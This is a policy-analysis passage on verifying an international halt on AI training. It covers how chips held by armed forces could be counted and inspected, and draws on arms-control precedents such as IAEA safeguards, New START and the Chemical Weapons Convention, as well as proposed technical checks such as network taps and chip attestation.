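Coe and Vaynman turn this concern into a general explanation of why arms control is rare. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another watches it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of acquiring a new military capability. If it succeeds, the other state finds out. If it fails, the other state has a chance *τ* of detecting the attempt. The first state can be persuaded not to cheat only if

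*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.*

Here *S* is the most the deal can offer it beyond what it would get if the deal collapsed, *G* is the gain from becoming newly armed compared with being caught and punished, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.2, *S* = 2 and *G* = 10, and *δ* close to 1, the chance of detection must be at least about 33%. If *G* rises to 18, the minimum rises to about 78%, so a state has to watch its rival more closely when the rival has more to gain from cheating.

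Satellites and spies may detect cheating well enough that no inspectors are needed. Otherwise the first state has to open up, which raises *τ* but also gives its rival information useful in a war. Beyond a certain level of openness, the rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Agreement is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is below that level. If openness did not create this danger, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

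Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The security office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam himself, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. He therefore had reason to fear inspections even with no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had some. The same misunderstanding could arise during a training halt if an army turned inspectors away from a legal data centre.

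Their other cases suggest that an agreement's design can matter a lot. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could also build. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting almost any Soviet missile facility at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own plants. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at one production site that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

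The cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them and other causes surely mattered too. In a more recent book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can lead some states to risk intensive verification.

### How far the argument applies to chips

AI chips are more like the aircraft of the 1930s than like battleships. They are small, and civilian companies use the same types as armed forces, which keep theirs in guarded buildings alongside other secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that a rival would want close inspections and that the inspected country would have strong reasons to refuse them.

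Reporting a number is much less intrusive than admitting an inspector. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, how severe the tradeoff between transparency and security is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond what the agreement requires, and how much the other side can already find out for itself. By these standards, a national total is fairly safe to report, but a list of addresses is much more dangerous because an attacker could use it immediately. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that see chips as crucial to their power to resist having all the locations known, but are cautiously optimistic that technical methods could allow monitoring without precise locations.

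The harm from disclosure would also vary by site and by country. The United States would lose almost nothing by declaring El Capitan, which its operators advertise, but could lose a great deal by declaring a cluster that no foreign government had found. American contracts, budget hearings and newspapers already reveal much about the country's military computing, while China publishes less. The same disclosure rule would therefore probably give Washington more new information than it gave Beijing, and Chinese negotiators might see it as a concession even though it looked equal.

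Baker is less worried about disclosing locations, because the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a data centre is more exposed than a nuclear force. Each superpower had missile submarines at sea that could retaliate even if the other destroyed every declared base. An army with most of its AI chips in two or three declared buildings might have no equivalent reserve.

### What nuclear exemptions gave up

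Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear material, and have left military holdings out of inspections in several ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. Its standard text for inspection agreements with these states is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw material from normal inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must promise not to make weapons from the material, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

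Paragraph 14 gives only limited support for leaving military chips out entirely. It requires the state to keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material it has withdrawn, while protecting classified knowledge of the military activity. A similar rule for chips would let a defence ministry keep inspectors out but require it to declare how many chips it had and of what kind.

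The drawback is that inspectors cannot check the declared quantity while the submarine is using the fuel. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told reporters the main technical challenge was to confirm that the uranium aboard when a submarine left harbour was still there when it returned. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine*, expects the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes to involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so one tonne enriched to 93% would be enough for about 37.

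No country has yet concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, so nobody knows how well it works. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, says Australia's arrangement will allow the IAEA to meet its technical objectives throughout the submarines' lives. In November, China argued that all the agency's members should decide how to monitor the fuel for South Korea's submarines, and Washington replied that the agency already had authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. An exemption can also spread once one country uses it. An InDepthNews article warned that the Australian and Brazilian programmes could encourage other militarily advanced countries to seek nuclear submarines.

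The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have a much broader exemption. The preamble to the UK government's (2018) agreement with the IAEA states that countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. Britain and the other four nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and can exclude material for national security reasons. Inspectors can therefore report on the material at the facilities they select, but not on how much the country has in total or how much is in weapons. Voluntary reporting can also lapse, as it did when China stopped sending the IAEA annual figures for its civilian plutonium after reporting its holdings for the end of 2016.

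A third dispute concerns material that states made before an agreement existed. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Two years later, diplomats in Geneva agreed on a negotiating mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. Pakistan, which fears that a ban on new production alone would lock in an Indian advantage, has blocked the talks for years. India and the recognised nuclear powers have resisted including old stocks.

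Excluding existing stocks would leave over a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium outside the accounts. If inspectors found some at an undeclared site, they would have to establish when the state had made it before they could call it a violation. Exempting chips that the armed forces already owned when a halt began would cause the same problem. The problem would be smaller for chips, because nobody could claim that a chip model launched in 2028 came from a 2027 stockpile.

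### An exempt stock has no ceiling

Even if the ministry refused to declare anything, its rivals could still work out from factory records and civilian counts that it had at most 60,000 chips. To keep the total secret, the state would also have to persuade factories to leave military deliveries out of the production ledger. It could then buy 300,000 chips, call them military and keep them out of both sets of records. Its rivals would have no upper limit on its military chips, and the state could assemble enough hardware for a very large banned run while staying within the rules.

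Harack and colleagues also rely on the finite supply of computing power to limit hidden projects. That reasoning fails if an unknown share of chip production goes to an exempt buyer. A defence exemption would deliberately recreate the blind spot that let Iraq hide its enrichment work from nuclear inspectors.

This reply defeats the case for a complete exemption, but much of the security objection remains. Inspectors can calculate the ceiling without knowing the addresses of military data centres, the number of chips in each or the chips' serial numbers. They also don't need to know within 90 days that an army has moved 5,000 chips from one base to another. A ministry could reasonably refuse to provide such details just for a count, and offer a confidential yearly total instead.

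The chip model is harder to leave out of a declaration, because inspectors need a separate balance for each model. A ministry that had bought smuggled chips would therefore have to either expose its supplier or make a false declaration. Smuggled chips are also among the most likely to be missing from the production ledger, so the ministry's rivals might not notice a false declaration.

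## The case that a count must be joined to checks on use

A training halt restricts what chips do, but a count only establishes how many there are. Suppose the ministry in the running example now honestly declares all 55,000 of its H100s, and inspectors find every one. The ministry could still start a banned training run that evening. Its chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a day, and in about nine months they could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP worked out earlier. Some researchers therefore want to add use verification, which checks what the counted chips are doing.

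### What a count leaves open

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work between the chip uses a state has declared and those it hasn't. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that models came from the training the state describes, and that the models, data and code obey the rules. For undeclared uses, they have to account for everything that known data centres did, and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A count helps with the search for hidden hardware. At known data centres, inspectors can use a count to work out how much computing they have to account for, but not what the chips were used for.

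A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these tasks the inspectors do worst, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the separate chances. If inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a hidden cluster but only a 5% chance of noticing a banned run in a declared one, the state would train in the declared one. Baker and colleagues add that this rule of thumb misses different kinds of small violations that add up, such as a run that uses some unaccounted-for time at declared sites and some hidden chips.

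In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) expects that even knowing a model's total training FLOP, or how a state divides its computing between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert development or deployment. A chip count is coarser than either. On this view, inspectors would need evidence that identifies each separate piece of AI work.

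Cankaya, however, has more demanding rules in mind than a halt. They include approval of each AI system before deployment and a list of forbidden uses. An approved model used for a forbidden propaganda campaign would look normal in any total. A halt with a compute threshold is simpler because it limits training FLOP. A trustworthy total would do much to verify such a halt, but the operator has to supply that total, and inspectors need some way to catch a false one.

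### Limiting the number of chips and the links between them

The mildest restriction on a counted defence stock is a ceiling written into the agreement. The earlier figure of 60,000 chips was only an estimate, but under a ceiling the state would promise to keep its armed forces below, say, 20,000 chips, and would destroy the rest or hand them to monitored civilian owners. A rival would learn the size of the stock and the chip models in it, but not where the chips were or what they were used for. States could start now with sales records and civilian counts, though nobody has yet compiled such accounts. A ceiling of 20,000 chips would slow a banned training run but not prevent it, because the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would still take only about two years.

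A stricter agreement could also split the permitted chips into small groups with slow links between them. Training across groups would then be slow because the chips would have to wait for each other's results, but an army could still run a translation model inside a single group. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the technical body restrict the speed and delay of links for this purpose. The right group size depends on the compute threshold. A group of 1,000 H100s would take about 40 years to complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, but only about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

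Inspectors would have to see the cabling, which could show a rival how the army organises its computing and which machines matter most. Some permitted work would also suffer. El Capitan depends on fast links between its processors, so splitting it up would ruin it for large weapons simulations. Network engineers can already slow a link with ordinary equipment, but convincing a rival that there is no second cable is much harder. Scher and Thiergart's warning about training runs spread over several sites also applies here, because the links would have to become slower as developers got better at training over poor connections.

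### Switching chips off

A chip without power cannot train anything, so an army could reassure its rivals by switching a cluster off and letting them confirm it. Running 55,000 H100s takes roughly 37 megawatts, at the ratio of chips to power in Epoch AI's world estimate. Inspectors could use meters, cameras and seals, all of which exist today, to check that the racks were drawing no power. They would see the building and the hardware but would not need access to any data.

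Switching off the chips would stop whatever the armed forces were using them for, including planning and intelligence work that the halt allows. A ministry might accept that for spare chips, or for a cluster it had bought to train models, but it is unlikely to switch off all its chips.

### Checking the work without reading it

For an army to keep its chips running, inspectors need a way to check the work without learning its contents. Cankaya describes a system that technicians could add to existing data centres to do this. Devices called network taps copy the data entering and leaving a group of servers and reduce it to hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from the data. Anyone with the data can compute the same hash again, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data, and changed data would give a different hash. The rival receives only the hashes,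 while the army keeps the data and a log of what it claims the servers were doing.

Later, the rival picks some of the hashes at random. The army must feed the matching data into a sealed computing facility on its own site, where each side has computers it trusts. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes, then repeat the declared work to see if it produces the recorded output. They also check whether the work was permitted, for instance whether the servers were running an approved model or training a new one. If both sides' computers agree, a brief verdict goes to the two governments. The army can see everything its rival receives, because a simple glass splitter sends each side a copy of the same light signal.

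This arrangement does not need a digital chip that both sides trust. Cankaya thinks such a chip is nearly impossible to make when the two sides are rivals, and points out that nuclear arms-control researchers worked on the problem for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple electronics.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If one in 1,000 records came from a banned run, about 2,300 checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, by the formula used earlier for counting chips. Cankaya argues that a state cheating in secret must get past every check, while its rival needs to catch it only once. The state should therefore hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if exposed, is greater than what it would gain by cheating.

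The rival would learn a lot about the building, though it would see no battle plans. Cankaya assumes constant monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch and how the taps are cabled. Sensors would detect stray radio and sound signals, and inspectors would occasionally examine the sensors and the optical parts that control where data can go. A spy could also leak information one bit at a time by making a device fail on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

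A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray striking a memory chip. Cankaya warns that states could dismiss real violations as malfunctions or treat malfunctions as violations, and leaves open what procedure would settle such cases. One commenter on Cankaya's paper could not see what anyone would build to fix this.

One version of the design also has a gap at military sites. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) place the taps at the outer edge of a data centre to stop the results of secret work from getting out. They acknowledge that this does not directly prevent the work itself. A company that trains a model in secret usually has to get it out of the building to make money from it, but an army could train a model and use it on the same machines, with officers reading its answers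 from a screen. Taps on the links between servers would make this harder, but those links carry far more data and are more expensive to monitor.

No such system is ready for use between rivals. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calls for pilot projects and questions how quickly factories could make enough taps. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

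Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need much less preparation. These methods work best when a violation involves many people, some of whom have doubts. They are likely to be weaker in a small military unit whose members have been vetted for loyalty and could go to prison for talking.

### Article VII of the draft treaty

Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft requires continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster and lets the technical body choose the methods. Its options include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and heat, features built into the chips, and a rerun of the declared work at the technical body's own facility. A rerun there would take military data off the base, which Cankaya's design avoids. The technical body could also limit the precision of a chip's arithmetic to separate AI from other work. That might suit some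 nuclear-weapons simulations, which generally need more precise numbers than AI training does.

The technical body would treat clusters differently depending on their likelihood of running AI and their sensitivity for national security. If the body cannot get enough assurance with its methods that a cluster is not doing banned work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must continually verify that they stay off. An air force could therefore ask for less intrusive checks, but it would lose the use of its cluster if it refused all of them.

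This rule gives defence ministries a strong reason to help develop confidential checks. It also lets an international body shut down a country's military computers because it has too little evidence, even if it has found no violation. Governments may find that harder to accept than the inspections, especially while these checks are still experimental.

### How quickly a state could break out

Checks on use can reveal a violation, but the state still has the chips. Breakout time is how long the state would need to resume banned training with chips already in the count. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

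A cluster that is running and fully linked has a breakout time close to zero, because its operators only have to start a different program. If the chips are off, they must first restart and test them. If the agreement has split the chips into small groups, engineers also need to install faster links. Chips in a monitored warehouse would take longer still, since someone would have to build a cluster to put them in. To stop an open breakout, rivals need to respond before the training is finished:

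*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < breakout time + length of the banned run.*

If the ministry in the example used only its own 55,000 chips, its rivals would have about nine months before it completed the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. If the government pooled all 920,000 chips in the country and could make them work together, its rivals would have little more than two weeks. Confidential checks would help rivals notice sooner but would not make a divided government decide faster.

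Tom Davidson makes a broader version of this criticism in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which addresses the AI Futures Project's proposed US-China deal, Plan A. The deal would hold back AI software from about 2030 while the world's stock of chips continued to grow. Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed, those chips would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve the software of their successors. He compares the chips to buildings made of dry tinder in a city trying to keep out a fire.

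Davidson reads the group's figures to mean that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. It would therefore be 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A year's progress could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. A state that broke the agreement could also start using published software techniques that the agreement had banned.

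These speeds are open to doubt. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time no matter how many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week to run, more chips will not produce its result on the first day. But Davidson's case does not depend on the most extreme figure, because rivals might need several days just to agree on a response.

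Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would keep its data centres where the other could destroy them, for example with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the principle is that progress should be reversible, so chips added after the deal would be destroyed if it broke down. A comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that AI research on legal chips would be tightly regulated and completely transparent. That should make the chips harder to redirect in secret, but it would not stop a government that decided to leave the agreement openly.

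Davidson knew of this answer and doubts it would work. Rivals might take too long to detect a violation, or the state that broke the deal might defend its data centres. His greatest worry is that the other side would choose not to attack. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return, and the Americans might already have copied their improved models to a safe place. So China might prefer to join the race instead. Davidson also notes that the threat would not cover the chips countries hold in "cold storage", about 80% of which would belong to the United States.

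Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the planners themselves estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will fail or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Davidson leans towards stopping the production of chips and factories first while allowing slow improvements in software. He admits that software would leak to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. His figures apply to a plan in which the stock of chips grows 10,000-fold, so they overstate the danger under a halt that also caps production. They are still a reason for a halt to limit the growth of the counted stock, including chips that inspectors have verified as idle.

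### When a low ceiling would be enough

A count could do the job without checks on use if it showed that the armed forces had too few chips to complete a banned run. The condition is:

*largest possible stock × effective speed per chip × length of halt < compute threshold.*

In the running example, the largest possible stock is the 60,000 chips calculated from the books, not the 55,000 the ministry declared. With a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the speed assumed earlier, the condition allows about 40,000 H100-equivalents during a one-year halt and about 4,000 during a ten-year halt. Under the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, it allows fewer than 100 for one year and fewer than ten for ten years. If the halt lasts until certain conditions are met, nobody can calculate a safe number in advance. States would have to lower the ceiling as time passed or introduce checks on use later.

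The calculation is cautious in one respect, because few governments would spend ten years training a model on ageing chips. But it understates the risk in others, because better software could produce dangerous abilities with less computing power, and an army could start from a model that a company had trained before the halt. Inspectors would still have to check what civilian chips were being used for, to make sure the armed forces were not borrowing time on civilian clusters.

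Baker and colleagues designed their methods for uses involving thousands of chips over several months, partly because smaller violations can go unnoticed among ordinary measurement errors. For stocks below that level, a ceiling may therefore give more assurance than checks on use. They caution that small-scale use of a frontier model could still be dangerous, but a training halt does not address that danger.

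Some government machines are already too large for this approach. El Capitan has more than 40,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. With a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would use up the whole American allowance for a one-year halt and would be about ten times the allowance for a ten-year halt.

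## Whether a defence site can be counted without exposing its secrets

Factory records and civilian counts can show, without anyone visiting a base, that the ministry in the running example has at most 60,000 chips, but they cannot confirm the 55,000 it declares. To check that figure, inspectors have to examine some military chips. Supporters of a universal count say inspectors could do this without learning what the chips are for. The supporters are probably right about that, since an inspector can count servers without reading any data. Locations, buildings and suppliers are harder to hide, and how much a rival learns about them depends on how inspectors check the chips.

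### Sharing locations in confidence

The oldest method is for a government to share the information only with its rival, as Washington and Moscow did with their coordinates and site diagrams under START I. New START, which took effect in 2011, required fresh data every six months, a unique identifier for every missile and bomber, and a notice when one moved. A chip agreement could similarly require a defence ministry to list its clusters, with the location and chip count of each, and let the other government's inspectors check the list against the racks.

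This needs no new technology, and it keeps the list from terrorists, journalists and third countries. But it gives the whole list to the rival, which is the most likely to use it for targeting. The disclosure is also permanent. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026, but each side still knows where the other's missile bases are.

### A sealed list, opened one site at a time

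A state can use cryptography to fix a declaration in advance and reveal it gradually. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a scheme for North Korea, which was unlikely to give the United States a full map of its nuclear sites before the two had agreed on anything. The scheme divides the map into 151,200 rectangles, each about a mile on each side. For every rectangle, the state writes down either the details of its site there or a note that it has none. It adds a long random number to each entry and computes a hash of the two together, which a rival cannot reverse. Without the random number, a rival could hash "no site" and see which rectangles were empty.

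The state then combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one hash remains. It gives the other side only this last hash, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper. To open one rectangle later, the state reveals the entry and the 18 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final one. If the result matches, the entry must have been in the declaration from the start. The other side learns nothing about any other rectangle. A similar grid over the contiguous United States would have roughly five million rectangles and need 23 hashes for each opening, which is trivial for a computer.

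Entries can also have layers, so that a defence ministry could first reveal that a site exists and disclose the number and model of its chips only just before the inspectors arrive. If a rival suspects a place, it can give the coordinates and ask the ministry to open the entry for that rectangle. If the entry lists no site, Philippe and colleagues would have the state admit a special inspection. This makes leaving a site out risky, although a rival can catch the omission this way only if it suspects the right place.

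The scheme needs two additions before it can support a chip count. The first is a numbered list of sites, because inspectors who picked rectangles at random would nearly always pick empty ones. The list reveals how many sites there are. The second is a way to check that the sealed entries add up to the declared total. Without it, the ministry could announce 55,000 chips, seal entries for only 40,000, and pass every inspection.

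The ministry could show that its sealed entries sum to 55,000 with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "passport" for each warhead that uses such proofs. Every time the warhead moves or goes for maintenance, its owner adds a sealed record and proves that the change obeys the treaty. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so that neither country has to trust the other's. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but no treaty has adopted it.

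A proof about records cannot establish that the records are true. Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases in which the United States and Russia already track their own warheads. Neither government would want to falsify these, because a false record could lead it to lose a warhead. The argument is weaker for chips. A ministry that lost 50 chips would be embarrassed but not in danger, so keeping a second, false inventory would be much less risky.

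### Opening racks at random

Once inspectors reach a site, they can test the declaration without opening everything. Suppose the ministry declares 100 sealed racks, each with 32 H100s, for a total of 3,200 chips. Ten of the racks are false: they contain dummies, and the real chips are somewhere else. If inspectors open five racks at random, the chance that all five are genuine is

*90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.58.*

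They therefore have about a 42% chance of finding at least one false rack. Inspecting 20 racks would raise the chance to about 90%. The chance falls sharply if the ministry has falsified fewer racks.

| Racks opened | Chance of detection with 10 false racks | Chance of detection with 2 false racks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 19% |
| 20 | 90% | 36% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 75% |

Repeating inspections makes small samples more useful. If inspectors opened five racks every three months, drawing a new random sample each time, they would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the ten false racks within a year. The number they should open depends on the compute threshold. The 320 missing chips could reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, but would take more than a century to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

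These odds hold only if the ministry cannot influence or predict the choice. But if the inspectors choose freely, they might pick the racks that most interest their spies. A joint lottery would protect both sides. Each side writes down a secret number and hands over its hash, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which rack to open. The ministry must also have no time to bring in real chips from elsewhere. Baker suggests posting inspectors at the exits during a visit and requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator cannot always claim to have just shipped the ones on the list.

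A sample of this kind tests correctness. If all 20 sampled racks are genuine, the ministry's statement about these 100 racks is probably close to true. The sample cannot test completeness, because the lottery only draws from the list and would miss any unlisted racks, such as another 100 in a tunnel.

Sampling makes it harder to fill that tunnel with declared chips. A ministry that moved them there would have to replace them with dummies to match its declared count. Random checks could expose the dummies, but could not detect chips that were never declared.

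### Counting under covers

New START let inspectors count warheads without seeing them. START I had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked that a missile carried no more than that. New START used the same rule only for bombers, contrary to Perry and Zhukov's description, and for missiles it counted the warheads actually on board. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, the hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes.

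Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and together they completed 328 before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. The counts did not cover warheads in storage or on short-range weapons. Perry and Zhukov cite an American estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 non-strategic warheads, and no treaty has counted them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more general rules for managed access, in which the host of an inspection can cover or withhold whatever is unrelated to the agreement. A member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to chemical weapons.

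No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, so these rules have been tested only in exercises. Inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared after joining in 2013. But an international inquiry later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017, so checking the declared stockpile was evidently not enough.

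Under managed access at a data centre, the ministry might switch off screens, remove or cover labels that name users or projects, and hang sheets over equipment outside the agreement. Inspectors would walk down the aisles, count the racks, and have a technician open those that the lottery selects, but they wouldn't use the computers themselves. They could also check for more chips in a hidden room by comparing the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should need, which Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. A meter that showed only a monthly total would not reveal which nights the army was using the chips most.

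The inspectors would still learn the size of the hall, its cooling and power supply, its guards' routines and roughly how much room it had to expand. To rule out secret rooms, they would also need to compare the building with its plans. Although the ministry can cover a label, it can't easily hide how thick the walls are from inspectors checking for false ones. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024) expect governments to object to on-site inspections as intrusive. They think governments' willingness to accept inspections will depend on how much they distrust each other and how seriously they take the risks of AI.

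Inspectors would also need to get in sooner. Under the chemical convention, a host can have up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before it must let them into the disputed area. In the meantime, they may check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. Those rules are reasonable for drums of nerve agent, but in four and a half days an officer could remove a lot of chips in the boot of a car.

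### Proving that a chip is real

Under New START, a state gained nothing by putting a fake warhead on a missile, because inspectors would count it towards the limit. They could therefore treat any covered shape as a warhead unless the host proved otherwise. A state that has diverted chips, however, wants inspectors to count more chips than are there, so that fewer seem to be missing. This makes a covered shape in a rack poor evidence of a chip.

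*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom American prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A state trying to deceive inspectors would have more resources and could control the whole building.

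Inspectors can test whether equipment works, but a stronger check uses a secret key inside the chip. Many advanced AI chips have a unique key that does not leave the hardware. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A chip with a copied sticker would fail because it lacks the original's key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then using the key for confirmation.

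The exchange involves only a short question and answer, so the inspector would not see the army's models or data. The ministry might still fear that altered software could leak information through the answer. The manufacturer controls the records, so Chinese officials would have to trust that Nvidia had not given the Pentagon spare keys for chips that did not exist. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret, although less secure versions could be available in months.

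Arms-control researchers faced a harder form of this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for inspectors to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its shape or exact composition, which were secret. Detectors measured the neutrons and gamma rays from a container, and a computer behind an "information barrier" compared the readings with agreed limits. The inspector saw only a green or red light, showing whether the container held weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass.

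Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never put an inspection agreement into force. One difficulty was that the host wanted to examine every part of the instrument to make sure it leaked nothing, while the inspector wanted to be sure the host had not rigged the green light. The instrument also could not measure how much plutonium a country had kept back.

Chips are much easier to inspect in one respect, because a product like the H100 is sold commercially and its shape is public. An inspector can hold one without learning a military secret. Chips designed for an intelligence agency would be an exception.

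### Bringing the chip to the inspector

Because an ordinary chip is not secret, inspectors may not need to visit the base. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests for exported chips. An official would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff there would examine it and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. The method is new, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its likely effectiveness as high.

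A training halt could adapt this for defence clusters, with a depot in each country that both governments monitor. The ministry would seal a list of its chips the same way as the list of sites, and the lottery would draw entries from it. If 1,000 of the 55,000 declared chips did not exist, about 126 requests would give a 90% chance of asking for at least one of them. The rival would learn the serial numbers of 126 chips but none of the addresses.

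The short deadline matters less here than it does for export controls. A chip brought to the depot counts towards the national total whether it came from a base or a tunnel. Inspectors would have to check that it was not also on a civilian register. They would also have to test its key, since Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could swap serial numbers or submit replicas.

An army might refuse to reinstall a chip that its rival had handled, in case someone had tampered with it. Scrapping all 126 chips would cost about $4 million at mid-2025 prices, a small fraction of the cluster's value. Some newer machines put several processors on one board, so technicians would have to send the whole board. Nobody has tried the method on military hardware, but it protects locations better than any form of site visit.

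### Seals and gates

Inspectors would need fewer visits if they could trust that a rack had not changed since the last one. They could attach a seal, such as a loop of optical fibre whose cut strands produce a random pattern of light. They would photograph the pattern, and anyone who opened the rack would have to break the loop. The seal does not reveal what the chips inside are doing. Baker reports that the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, so inspectors know how to manage them in large numbers.

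The IAEA often seals containers that can stay shut for years, but a working rack has to be opened for repairs. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, a ministry with 55,000 chips would replace about 250 a year, or roughly five a week. It would also open racks to fix faulty cables and fans. Each repair would need a witness or a camera, or a new seal at the next visit, so seals are much more practical for crates of spare chips than for working racks. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

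Instead of watching each rack, inspectors could watch the gate. After one full count, they would use a simple sum:

*chips at the site = first count + arrivals − departures.*

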